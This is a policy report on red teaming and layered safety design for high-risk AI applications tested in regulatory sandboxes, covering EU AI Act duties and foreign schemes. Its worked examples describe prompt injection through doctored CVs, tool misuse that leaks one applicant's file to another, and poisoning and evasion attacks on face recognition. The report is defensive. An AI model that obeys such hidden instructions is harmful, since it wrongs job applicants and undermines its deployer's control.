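# Red teaming and layered safety by design for high-risk AI applications in regulatory sandboxes

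## What are AI sandboxes, red teaming and safety by design?

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises time-limited testing of a new product. The European Union requires each member state to have at least one artificial intelligence (AI) sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, according to the 2026 wording of the law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. A participating company can find out where its product is unsafe or unlawful before selling it. How much it learns depends on how hard testers try to make the product fail and on how the company built it. Two older engineering practices, red teaming and safety by design, address these factors. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers or misusers to find failures. Safety by design means removing or reducing risks while designing a system, before relying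 on warnings or later fixes.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

*From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot, 2024) traces the term "sandbox" to computer science, where it means a separate virtual environment for trying out code that might damage working systems. This kind of sandbox is a test environment, meaning the isolated computers, data and accounts in which an application runs during a test. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may involve no special computers.

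Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, brought the word "sandbox" from programming into regulation. In *Regulatory sandbox*, a November 2015 report to the Treasury, the FCA proposed a "safe space" where firms could try new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Applications opened in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Histories that date the first regulatory sandbox to 2015 count from the proposal. The word was a slightly odd fit, because a programmer's sandbox is isolated from the live environment. The FCA's 2016 announcement of its first group of firms, *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms*, described tests in a live environment, with protection for consumers.

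Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly. Genicot lists them for smart meters, digital health products, drones and self-driving vehicles, and several data protection authorities set up their own. The European Commission included AI regulatory sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Marcelin recounts in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, and legislators adopted the Act in 2024.

The definition now in force is in Article 3(55), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. An AI regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework set up by a competent authority, the public body that runs the scheme and supervises the test. It lets a provider, the company that develops an application and puts it on the market, develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time. The two sides first agree a sandbox plan covering the aims, conditions, timetable and methods. Testing may take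 place in real-world conditions "where appropriate", so live trials are now optional rather than the scheme's whole purpose.

This model also differs from the British one in two other ways. First, it is mandatory for every member state, whereas earlier authorities often acted on their own initiative, as *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) stresses. Second, its legal relief is narrower than the word "sandbox" tends to suggest. Regulatory sandboxes in general can include temporary exemptions from particular rules, and the common principles that EU member states agreed in early December 2026 still allow for them (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Article 57 of the AI Act protects participants from administrative fines if they keep to the plan and follow the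 authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to third parties.

A regulatory sandbox often doesn't come with a test environment. Genicot reviewed the AI sandboxes that data protection authorities had established before the Act and found that they provided legal advice but no technical infrastructure. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) to the Commission's implementing regulation of November 2026, which Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces in English, encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to it, but don't require them to. A company could therefore spend months in a regulatory sandbox, receive good advice about its paperwork, and leave without anybody having attacked its product.

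### What makes an application high-risk

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk applications, which can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. AI can fall into this category either because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes recruitment, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits.

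Whether an AI tool is in the high-risk category depends on its use, so the same language model could be part of both high-risk tools and tools that are not. In the European Commission's *Employment* examples, a tool that scores applicants and gives recruiters a "top 5" is high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision, even though they may override it. Tools that schedule interviews or file the contents of CVs in a searchable database are exempt from the high-risk duties because these are narrow procedural tasks. A tool that helps a jobseeker polish a CV is outside the category altogether.

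Testing a model alone cannot establish whether a high-risk application is safe. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The application also includes the data the model takes in, the tools it can operate, the people who use it and the setting they work in. The company that assembles the application often did not train the model. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds a model into a system, whether the model is its own or another company's.

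When a developer tests the ranking tool's model on its own, the testers write the inputs. Once the model is inside the hiring tool, the inputs come from job applicants, and one of them may try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the application reads so that it wrongly follows them. How much damage this does depends on parts of the system outside the model. If the tool can only produce a score, a successful injection moves one applicant up a list, but if it can also send rejection letters, the same injection might lead it to reject everyone else. Testing the model alone also doesn't show how recruiters will use the ranking, and a recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 applications may accept it without opening a single CV.

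An application can also be safer than the model it uses. If a model gives bad answers on some subject, that does no harm in a product that never passes it questions on that subject. Test results from the model's developer are a sensible place to start, but they don't transfer to the application.

### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War war games, in which American planners had a "red" team play the Soviet side and try to defeat the plans of their own "blue" team. By the first half of the 1970s, the US military was also using small groups, often called tiger teams, to test the security of its shared computers by trying to break in, and they usually succeeded. AI developers later borrowed the term and broadened its meaning. An AI red team may include security specialists, doctors, lawyers or members of the public, and increasingly also other AI programs that generate attacks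 in bulk. It looks for ways to break into the system, ways people with legitimate access could misuse it, and harmful behaviour that occurs without an attack.

People often confuse red teaming with benchmarking, penetration testing and auditing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Running 1,000 standard CVs through every ranking tool on the market would allow a fair comparison between them. Red teaming rarely allows such a comparison, but red teamers can change their approach when an attack fails. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. For the hiring tool, a penetration tester would probably examine the login page and the servers, while a red team might only submit job applications. An audit checks evidence against written criteria, such as whether the company kept records and ran the tests it promised.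 An auditor can complete one without using the application. These practices can overlap. A red team may hire penetration testers, and its successful attacks often become test items in later benchmarks.

The usual measure in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. It is easy to misread because it depends on the attackers as much as on the application. A rate of zero could mean that the defence is strong or that the testers made little effort. Red teaming can show that a failure exists, but not that none is left.

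### Safety by design and layered defence

Safety by design means removing hazards first, then guarding against whatever remains, and only then warning the user. Product engineers settled on this order long before AI, and European machinery law has followed it for decades. Lowering a machine's force until it cannot crush a hand does more for safety than adding a guard, and much more than adding a warning sticker. Leaving the ability to send letters out of the hiring tool likewise removes a hazard, whereas a line in the manual asking recruiters to use their judgement only warns them.

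Some risk always remains after the design stage. A layered defence therefore uses several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth, an idea they took from military planning. In a typical power reactor, the ceramic fuel holds most of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipework enclose the tubes, and a containment building surrounds them all. Control systems and trained operators back up these barriers, and plans for evacuating nearby residents are the last layer.

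How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the other two, the figure is still one in ten, and the second and third layers add no protection. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. The standard example is Fukushima in 2011, where a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators along with the electrical equipment meant to distribute their power. An AI application with two filters built on the same underlying model could fail in a similar way. A red team that attacks the whole stack might reveal this weakness, which counting the layers would not.

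### One hiring tool, from application to exit report

Marcelin, drawing on work by Claudio Novelli and colleagues, divides a regulatory sandbox into phases before, during and after testing. The steps in each phase are illustrated here with a hypothetical company of twenty people whose tool reads CVs and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The test figures below are invented.

*Application.* The company applies to its national competent authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) sets out much of the procedure, though it is a draft and the adopted version differs in places. Under the draft, a system qualifies if it is not yet on the market, or if its provider is about to modify it substantially. The authority considers, among other things, how much the applicant needs help, how innovative the system is and what regulators could learn. Under the European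 Commission's *Article 58*, the authority must answer within three months, and a provider may apply together with a deployer, the organisation that will use the application. Our company applies with a recruitment agency, which helps because the agency supplies the users and the setting. Safety by design should already be visible at this point, and here the company has decided that its tool will only rank job applicants.

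In the *sandbox plan*, the company and the authority agree on objectives, scope, an end date, the legal requirements they will examine and the safeguards against risk. Because CVs are personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. Article 57 does not mention red teaming, so if the company wants it or the authority insists on it, the plan is the place to include it. The plan might state who will attack the system, what they may target, when they must stop and what counts as success. Here the two sides agree that an attack succeeds if it gets an unqualified applicant into the top five.

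*Test.* The team runs the tool in a test environment with made-up applicants. They first run a benchmark that compares how the tool ranks equally qualified men and women. Then the red team submits 200 doctored CVs, and 60 of them reach the top five, an attack success rate of 30%. One tester also notices that, even without an attack, the tool marks down gaps in employment, which penalises people who took parental leave. Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of significant risks like these and allows the authority to suspend the test if no effective mitigation is possible.

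To repair the tool, the company first changes its design, although just adding a filter for suspicious text would be easier. It splits the tool into one part that extracts qualifications into fixed fields and another that ranks applicants using only those fields. It also removes employment gaps from the ranking. Then it adds the filter as a further layer, along with a screen that shows recruiters the reasons for each score.

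In the retest, two of the original 200 attacks succeed (1%). Those attacks were aimed at the old design, so the red team tries again as an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes approach in response. This time, 24 of 200 new attempts succeed (12%). The filter also flags 30 of 1,000 honest CVs, many of them from applicants who use accessibility software, and the company has to fix that too. If the authority agrees, the next step may be a supervised trial with real applicants at the agency.

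When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did and learned, within two months under the Commission's draft. The company can submit the report in its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold, and the assessors must take it positively into account. The report is not an approval, and the recitals in Europalov state that leaving a regulatory sandbox brings no presumption of conformity. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the Act's duties for hiring systems start to apply, and they apply whether or not a provider has been through a sandbox. The report can be published only if both the company and the authority agree, so competitors with the same weakness may never hear of it. The findings also describe only one version of one application. If the company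 later replaces the model, that may amount to what the recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* call a substantial modification, which can require a new conformity assessment, and the 12% figure would be of little use in judging the new version.

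## What does the law require of an application tested in a sandbox?

The company with the CV-ranking tool and the authority chose to put a red team in the sandbox plan, though neither had to. Neither Article 57 of the AI Act nor the Commission's December 2025 draft of the detailed rules for sandboxes mentions red teaming, and the sandbox laws of Texas, Utah and South Korea don't require it. A duty to red-team a high-risk application before it goes on sale can only be inferred from broader requirements on risk and security. That inference is fairly strong for some applications, but it leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid red teaming.

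### What a sandbox plan must contain

Article 57, in the 2024 text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires authorities to provide guidance, supervision and support "as appropriate" to identify risks and to examine testing, mitigation measures and their effectiveness. An authority probably cannot judge how well a filter blocks prompt injection unless somebody tries to get an injection past it. But "as appropriate" leaves the authority free to decide that reading the company's documents is enough.

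The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, slightly tightened Article 57(5) in July 2026 by requiring that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for sandbox projects.

The European Commission's draft implementing regulation, written before the July amendment, is weaker on this point. It requires the sandbox plan to set out risk safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents only "when considered necessary and appropriate" given the likely risks. Read literally, this would let the two parties agree that a hiring tool needs no safeguards. The amendment rules out that reading, because an implementing regulation cannot relax the Act it implements. The parties must now agree on some safeguards, but they may still choose safeguards that no one tests by attacking them.

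The European Commission took comments on the draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, and adopted the rules in November as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. The details below come from the draft, and the adopted version may differ on some of them.

The draft provides for two documents at the end of a project. A "written proof" lists the activities the participant successfully carried out and the legal requirements the authority evaluated. The exit report adds the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them, useful tools and benchmarks, and any serious incidents. Neither document has the force of a declaration of conformity, in which a provider takes responsibility for its product meeting the Act. Neither list has an obvious place for an attack success rate, such as the 12% that adaptive attackers still achieved after the repairs in the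 hiring example. An authority could and should include that number in the exit report, but it could instead truthfully write that the company had successfully completed security testing.

Under the draft, the authority can publish key findings that contain no confidential information, even if the company won't agree to publish the exit report. Information counts as open unless the plan marks it as confidential, so a company that wants to keep its weaknesses private has to consider confidentiality before anyone has found them.

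The rules don't require red teaming, but it can become binding if a company includes it in its sandbox plan. Under the draft, the test can be suspended if the company breaks the conditions in the plan. The company's protection from fines also depends on following the plan. If the plan provides for 200 attacks and the company quietly drops them when the schedule slips, it risks suspension and the loss of that protection.

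### Duties that point towards red teaming

The requirements that every high-risk application will have to meet offer a more promising legal basis than the sandbox rules. Article 9 of the 2024 Act, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate their seriousness, and take measures against them. The estimate must cover normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Job applicants have long tailored their CVs to screening software, so a provider could hardly call a manipulated CV unforeseeable.

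Article 9 also requires safety by design, in the order that product engineers use. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that leaves a dangerous function in place and warns recruiters about it in the manual has skipped the first step, unless it can show that removing the function wasn't feasible.

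Testing must take place before the product goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. For the hiring tool, the company might decide that no more than 2% of doctored CVs may reach the top five. If the adaptive attackers then get 12% of theirs into the top five, the tool has failed, and the company can't raise the threshold to 15% afterwards. This rule is valuable, but the Act doesn't set the threshold or require the company to include attacks in its tests. A company could define its metrics for ordinary CVs only, pass, and argue that it had complied with Article 9.

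Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which compares the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Under Article 15(5), as reproduced by DATUREX, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

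That list doesn't name prompt injection, but a doctored CV is plainly an input designed to make the model err, and the applicant who submits it is an unauthorised third party trying to alter an output. A recruiter who misuses the tool has permission to use it, so that case falls under foreseeable misuse in Article 9 instead. A red team that covers both applicants and recruiters would therefore produce evidence under both articles.

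A provider could probably comply with Article 15 without any red teaming in some cases, because the article requires resilience but doesn't specify how to achieve it. The law firm Lewis Silkin also points out that security measures need only be proportionate to the circumstances and the risks. For a credit-scoring model that reads only numerical fields from a bank's own database, ordinary security testing and some data quality checks might be enough. But the hiring tool reads free text from applicants who want a particular result, and it is difficult to imagine convincing evidence of its resilience that doesn't include tests in which someone poses as a dishonest applicant.

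The amended AI Act deems a high-risk system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to test and review the security of their products regularly, but it doesn't mention red teams either. This deemed compliance covers only cybersecurity, so the provider of a tool that penalises parental leave without being attacked would still have to address that under the AI Act's other requirements. Providers will also look to harmonised standards to see what is enough to comply, but Marcelin's timeline of October 2026 lists only one as published, on quality management.

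### Where EU law does call for attacks

The AI Act requires adversarial testing of certain AI models, but not of applications. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex on the required documentation gives red teaming as an example of such testing. These duties have applied since August 2025.

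The developer of a large model must have it adversarially tested, but a company that turns the same model into a system for ranking job applicants is not expressly required to test that system in this way. The rules differ because Article 55 addresses dangers that spread from one model to thousands of products, and only a few large companies have to comply. This leaves a gap where the hiring tool is vulnerable, because the model's developer will not have tested how the tool handles a doctored CV or what the tool can do after reading one.

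The July 2026 amendments narrow this gap a little by adding fines for breaching the duty in Article 25(4). Under that duty, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must have a written agreement that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. A twenty-person company could use this duty to ask a large supplier for the results of relevant adversarial tests, but it may not have the bargaining power to get them.

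Another part of the same amendments comes closer to requiring red teaming for applications. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban extends to systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that without making such attempts itself. The amending regulation mentions red teaming only once, as a permission: the next recital states that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance,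 where national law provides a defence. Hiring and credit tools fall outside this ban, so for them the duty to withstand attacks still rests on the more general wording of Article 15.

### Testing on real people

A live trial might harm people, unlike an attack on made-up applicants in a test environment, and the law on live trials is much more specific. Article 60 governs real-world testing outside a sandbox, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI* reproduces it with the Act's other rules on testing. The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The authority must approve the plan, although if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why.

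People taking part must give informed consent. Under Article 61, they must be told the purpose and duration of the test, any inconvenience it may cause them, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Law enforcement tests don't require consent where asking for it would prevent the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the person. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or stop the test.

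Article 60 also requires that the provider can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For the hiring tool, the agency must keep every application the tool ranked low, and a recruiter must be able to bring one back before the job is filled. The rule also limits what a red team may do in a live trial. A doctored CV that reaches the top five pushes a real applicant down to sixth place, so the testers would have to remove it before a recruiter acts on the list.

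Under Article 58, the authority and the participant agree on the safeguards for live testing in a sandbox. Since July 2026, the sandbox plan must also incorporate the testing plan from Article 60 "where applicable". This suggests that Article 60's protections should apply in a sandbox too, but it is unclear whether every condition carries over automatically. An authority can remove the doubt by writing the conditions on consent, withdrawal and reversibility into the sandbox plan.

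A new Article 60a lets member states allow live tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. It applies most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits reversibility, presumably because the effects of a collision can't be reversed. For these products, more of the protection has to come from design and prior testing.

The Act itself also requires an isolated test environment when sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Article 59 allows this reuse if the project serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health, energy or transport. Participants must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, restrict access to authorised people, and delete the data at the end. A private hiring tool would probably not qualify, so our company will have to use invented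 CVs or rely on consent or another ground in data protection law.

### Fines and damages

Protection from fines is the main legal benefit of an EU sandbox, but it is easy to overestimate. A provider that breaches the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But the Act mostly doesn't apply to testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A company that attacks its own unreleased tool in a closed test environment therefore has little risk of being fined under the Act, even outside a sandbox.

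The protection from fines matters more under other laws, particularly data protection law, where fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover. It covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance on compliance. Suppose a red team gets the hiring tool to reveal one applicant's CV to another. The company shouldn't be fined if the data protection authority helped supervise the test and the company followed its advice, but it may be if the authority only received a copy of the plan.

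The sandbox offers no protection from claims for damages. A job applicant who is rejected because of a faulty live test can sue under ordinary EU and national liability law. This is right in principle, since the applicant didn't choose to bear the risk of the company's experiment. But it also gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for weaknesses. Where liability depends on fault, a red-team report showing that the company knew of a weakness could become evidence against it. The draft implementing regulation adds to this incentive by requiring the sandbox authority to give market surveillance authorities information about the system if they later ask for it.

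That advice would often be bad, because a company may also be at fault if it never tested for an obvious attack. But EU law does not explicitly give companies credit for testing.

### When the duties begin

The *Digital Omnibus* appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. The legislators' stated reasons included late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

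These dates could leave our company too little time to test its product in the sandbox. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and our company applies the same day, the authority has three months to answer. It might not accept the application until 2 November 2027, one month before the hiring duties begin. A month is too short to agree a plan, attack the product, redesign it and attack it again. Companies in countries that open their sandboxes earlier will have an advantage.

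Some companies may skip the sandbox because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before its duties start, until their design changes significantly. Once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on sale, the provider may keep selling units of the same design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 without any adversarial testing could stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that spends that autumn in a sandbox and launches in January 2028 must meet them all.

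The amendments also allow the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to run a sandbox at EU level. It would serve mainly applications built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they use, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Our hiring company, which buys its model from someone else, would stay with its national authority. Before the amendments passed, the law firm CMS expected the EU sandbox to operate from 2028. The final text contains no date, and it permits but does not require the Office to establish the sandbox.

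The recommendation on regulatory sandboxes that member states agreed in early December 2026 changes little for AI sandboxes, because they already have their own law and the Commission planned the recommendation for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, according to Europalov. Divissenko (2026) writes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the Commission's September proposal for it looks like a modest, non-binding exercise in coordination, but he considers it more ambitious than that. The recommendation calls for clear rules on participants' liability and for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, The Brussels Times reported.

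### Outside the EU

Schemes outside the EU tend to offer more relief from existing rules but, like the EU's, they state their safety conditions in general terms.

| Scheme | Legal status | What a participant gets | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since January 2026 | Up to 36 months of testing without the rules the state waives | A plan for reducing harm; quarterly reports |
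| Utah | In force since May 2024 | An agreement that may reduce fines or allow time to correct a breach | A plan to monitor and minimise risks; limits on users and scope |
| US SANDBOX Act | Senate bill of September 2025 | Renewable two-year waivers of federal rules | An account of likely harms and how to reduce them |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Government proposal of October 2025 | Temporary changes to particular rules | Supervision; core safety and rights protections stay in place |
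| South Korea | Technology sandbox since 2019; general AI law since January 2026 | Temporary permits or exemptions, normally for two years | Liability insurance; conditions set case by case |

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act doesn't require sandbox participants to carry out red teaming, but it gives companies a reason to do so, inside the sandbox or out. A company has a defence against the state's claims if it discovered its own violation through testing, which expressly includes adversarial and red-team testing. This defence directly addresses the worry that a damaging report will end up in court.

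The defence may have limited value. Most of the Texas prohibitions on private companies concern AI built with the intent to cause a particular harm, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm, and it is unclear how often red teaming would reveal a harm that the company intended. The defence also applies to the state's enforcement of that statute, and gives no general immunity from private lawsuits. A similar defence could be more useful in a system like the EU's, where a provider can break the rules unintentionally.

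Utah's scheme works through individual agreements, so its AI office could require red teaming in any of them. In 2025 the legislature moved the expiry of the law behind the scheme to July 2027. The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced, would let companies seek waivers through the White House science office that could last up to ten years. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

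Britain has no general AI statute, and its regulators run their existing sandboxes under existing powers. The Growth Lab would go further by relaxing legal requirements, which needs legislation. South Korea's AI Framework Act requires risk management for "high-impact" applications and very large models, but it doesn't require red teaming of the applications. The country's older technology sandbox requires participants to carry liability insurance. This insurance compensates victims but doesn't identify faults, though an insurer might well ask for security tests before quoting a price.

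### Should red teaming be mandatory?

The first argument for a mandatory red-teaming clause is that the derivation above is weak. If Articles 9 and 15 already imply that some applications need adversarial testing, it would be better for the law to say so than to let each company and authority work it out. A common rule would also reduce forum shopping. Marcelin warns that providers might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes, and a country hoping to attract start-ups has little reason to be the only one that requires a red team. Finally, a sandbox is an unusually good place for red teaming because the product isn't yet on sale, so changing its design is still fairly cheap, and a public authority can check whether the attackers really tried.

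Small firms would object to the cost. If two outside testers each spend ten days on the hiring tool at €1,000 a day, the company owes €20,000 before it has repaired anything, and a retest might add half as much again. This is a serious expense for a firm of twenty people. The draft rules let small and medium-sized companies participate for free, but they still have to pay the testers and the engineers who fix the problems found. The authority may also charge them for exceptional costs that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen from the plan.

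If an authority supplies the testers and includes them in the plan from the start, their cost is hardly exceptional, so a small company shouldn't have to pay it. Authorities could share a team between several projects, and a credit tool and a benefits tool with similar designs could face many of the same attacks. The Act already lets small providers run simpler quality management systems, provided they keep the necessary rigour and level of protection. A red-team clause could work in the same way, with a two-day exercise for a tool that only produces a score and a much longer one for a tool that can send letters or move money. But every product should be attacked, whatever the size of the company, because an applicant rejected by a start-up's software is no better off than one rejected by a large company's.

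A harder problem is that sandboxes are voluntary. If companies had to pay for red teaming inside a sandbox but could sell their products without it outside, the requirement might drive away those that most need testing and leave the careful ones that would have hired a red team anyway. A duty that applied only inside sandboxes would therefore be a mistake unless the sandbox offered something in return. Giving the test results real weight in the conformity assessment would help, as would a defence like the one in Texas for violations that a company finds, reports and promptly fixes. Explicitly requiring adversarial testing for all exposed high-risk applications, in or out of a sandbox, would remove the problem, but legislators would have to reopen a law they have only just amended to lighten its burden.

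Compulsory red teaming could also become a formality. A company could hire friendly testers, record no successful attacks and cite the result for years. To prevent this, a clause requiring red teaming would have to specify who the attackers are, how much time and access they get, whether they may adapt to the defence, and what result counts as failure.

A sensible compromise would be to make adversarial testing the default in every sandbox plan for a high-risk application that reads material from outsiders or can act without a person's approval. The parties could omit it only if they recorded their reasons. This probably needs no new legislation, because under the Commission's draft, authorities must take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act. With one extra field in the template for sandbox plans,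 every authority would have to ask about adversarial testing, and a company that didn't want it would have to explain why in writing.

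## How is an application red-teamed under supervision?

Spain has published unusually detailed instructions for securing an application in an AI sandbox. Its AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), produced a series of guides from the country's pilot sandbox, with help from the participating companies, technical advisers, likely competent authorities and a group of experts. The non-binding Guide 11, dated 10 December 2025, covers cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act. It consists mostly of tables that pair vulnerabilities with controls, one of which is to have a blue team build the model and a red team attack it. AESIA describes this arrangement in only a few lines, so a provider needs other sources to turn it into a procedure.

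One of the guide's two running examples is a system that records attendance at work. In a companion guide of examples, AESIA (2025) describes cameras that recognise employees as they enter and leave, without the employees doing anything, so that the employer can count their hours. The system is high-risk because it falls under the biometrics heading of Annex III. It is a good example for red teaming because employees have an obvious motive to attack it, which is to be paid for days they did not work. The system is hypothetical and AESIA gives no attack results for it, so the test figures below are invented.

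### Assets, attackers and attacks

The provider first lists its assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to change, copy or disable. For the attendance system, these include the training photographs, the labels that link each face to a name, the model, the cameras and the attendance records. The provider then lists everyone who can access those assets and what each of them is allowed to do. These records can be simple. In AESIA's other example, which covers a system that decides applications for public aid, a small company keeps its list in ordinary office software.

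The list of possible attackers follows from the list of assets. An employee may want to be recorded as present while absent. A technician with access to the labels could attach one employee's name to another's face, and an outsider may want the biometric data. AESIA rightly counts insiders with inappropriate access, as well as outsiders, as unauthorised third parties.

AESIA's example leaves out the employer. A supervisor who can edit attendance records could delete overtime, and many employees would worry about that more than about a colleague cheating the system. A red team should test for this too, even though it is foreseeable misuse rather than an outside attack. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, recommends testing from the viewpoint of the affected user as well as the attacker. Here the affected user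 is an employee who came to work but whom the cameras missed.

Four classes of attack matter most for a predictive system, which sorts or scores its inputs:

| Attack | What the attacker does | In the attendance system |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model so that it learns something false | A technician swaps the names on two employees' photographs |
| Evasion | Gives the finished model an input designed to cause an error | An employee wears a printed pattern that makes the camera see a colleague |
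| Inversion | Uses the model's answers to learn about its training data | An outsider finds out whether a particular person's face was in it |
| Extraction | Uses the model's answers to build a copy of it | An attacker makes a copy on which to rehearse evasion in private |

In the English edition, "investment attacks" is a mistranslation of "inversion attacks". AESIA also covers tampering with components from suppliers, overloading the system, and inferring secrets from physical traces such as power consumption or response times. It warns that the catalogue is incomplete.

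Face recognition has been evaded in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions people wearing glasses whom systems misidentified in high-security settings. It treats predictive and generative AI separately, because an application built on a language model has further weaknesses. These include prompt injection, data leakage and misuse of tools. In data leakage, the application reveals something confidential, such as another user's questions or a private file. In misuse of tools, an attacker gets the application to send, delete, buy or look up something for them. One attack can involve all three. For example, an instruction hidden in a CV might lead a hiring tool to open another applicant's file and email the contents to a stranger.

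At the end of this step, the authority should have the list of assets, the list of attackers, and a reason for every class of attack the provider proposes to leave out. Omissions matter most because nobody will test for an attacker who isn't on the list.

### What counts as a failure

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending an acceptable level of risk, because that level depends too much on how the application is used. The provider and the authority therefore have to agree on the thresholds that Article 9 requires.

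Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, prepares its tests. Its staff first write down the types of attack they will try and the rules for scoring them, because without scoring rules two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. The staff rank findings as critical, high or medium according to what the user asked for and how much closer the answer brought that user to causing harm. Scale AI has an interest in making red teaming sound like specialist work, but this advice is free to follow.

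For the attendance system, the company and the authority might agree that at most 1% of impersonation attempts may create a false record, and that the cameras may miss at most 0.5% of ordinary arrivals and departures. The second limit is needed because the easiest way to stop impostors is to make the system reject more faces, and honest employees would then lose pay. This limit should hold separately for groups the cameras may recognise less well, such as people with darker skin or people who wear headscarves. Scale AI's testers similarly count it as a failure when a language model refuses a legitimate request.

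The authority needs to see these dated criteria before the first attack. A provider that writes them afterwards will be tempted to dismiss an embarrassing result as an edge case.

### Access and methods

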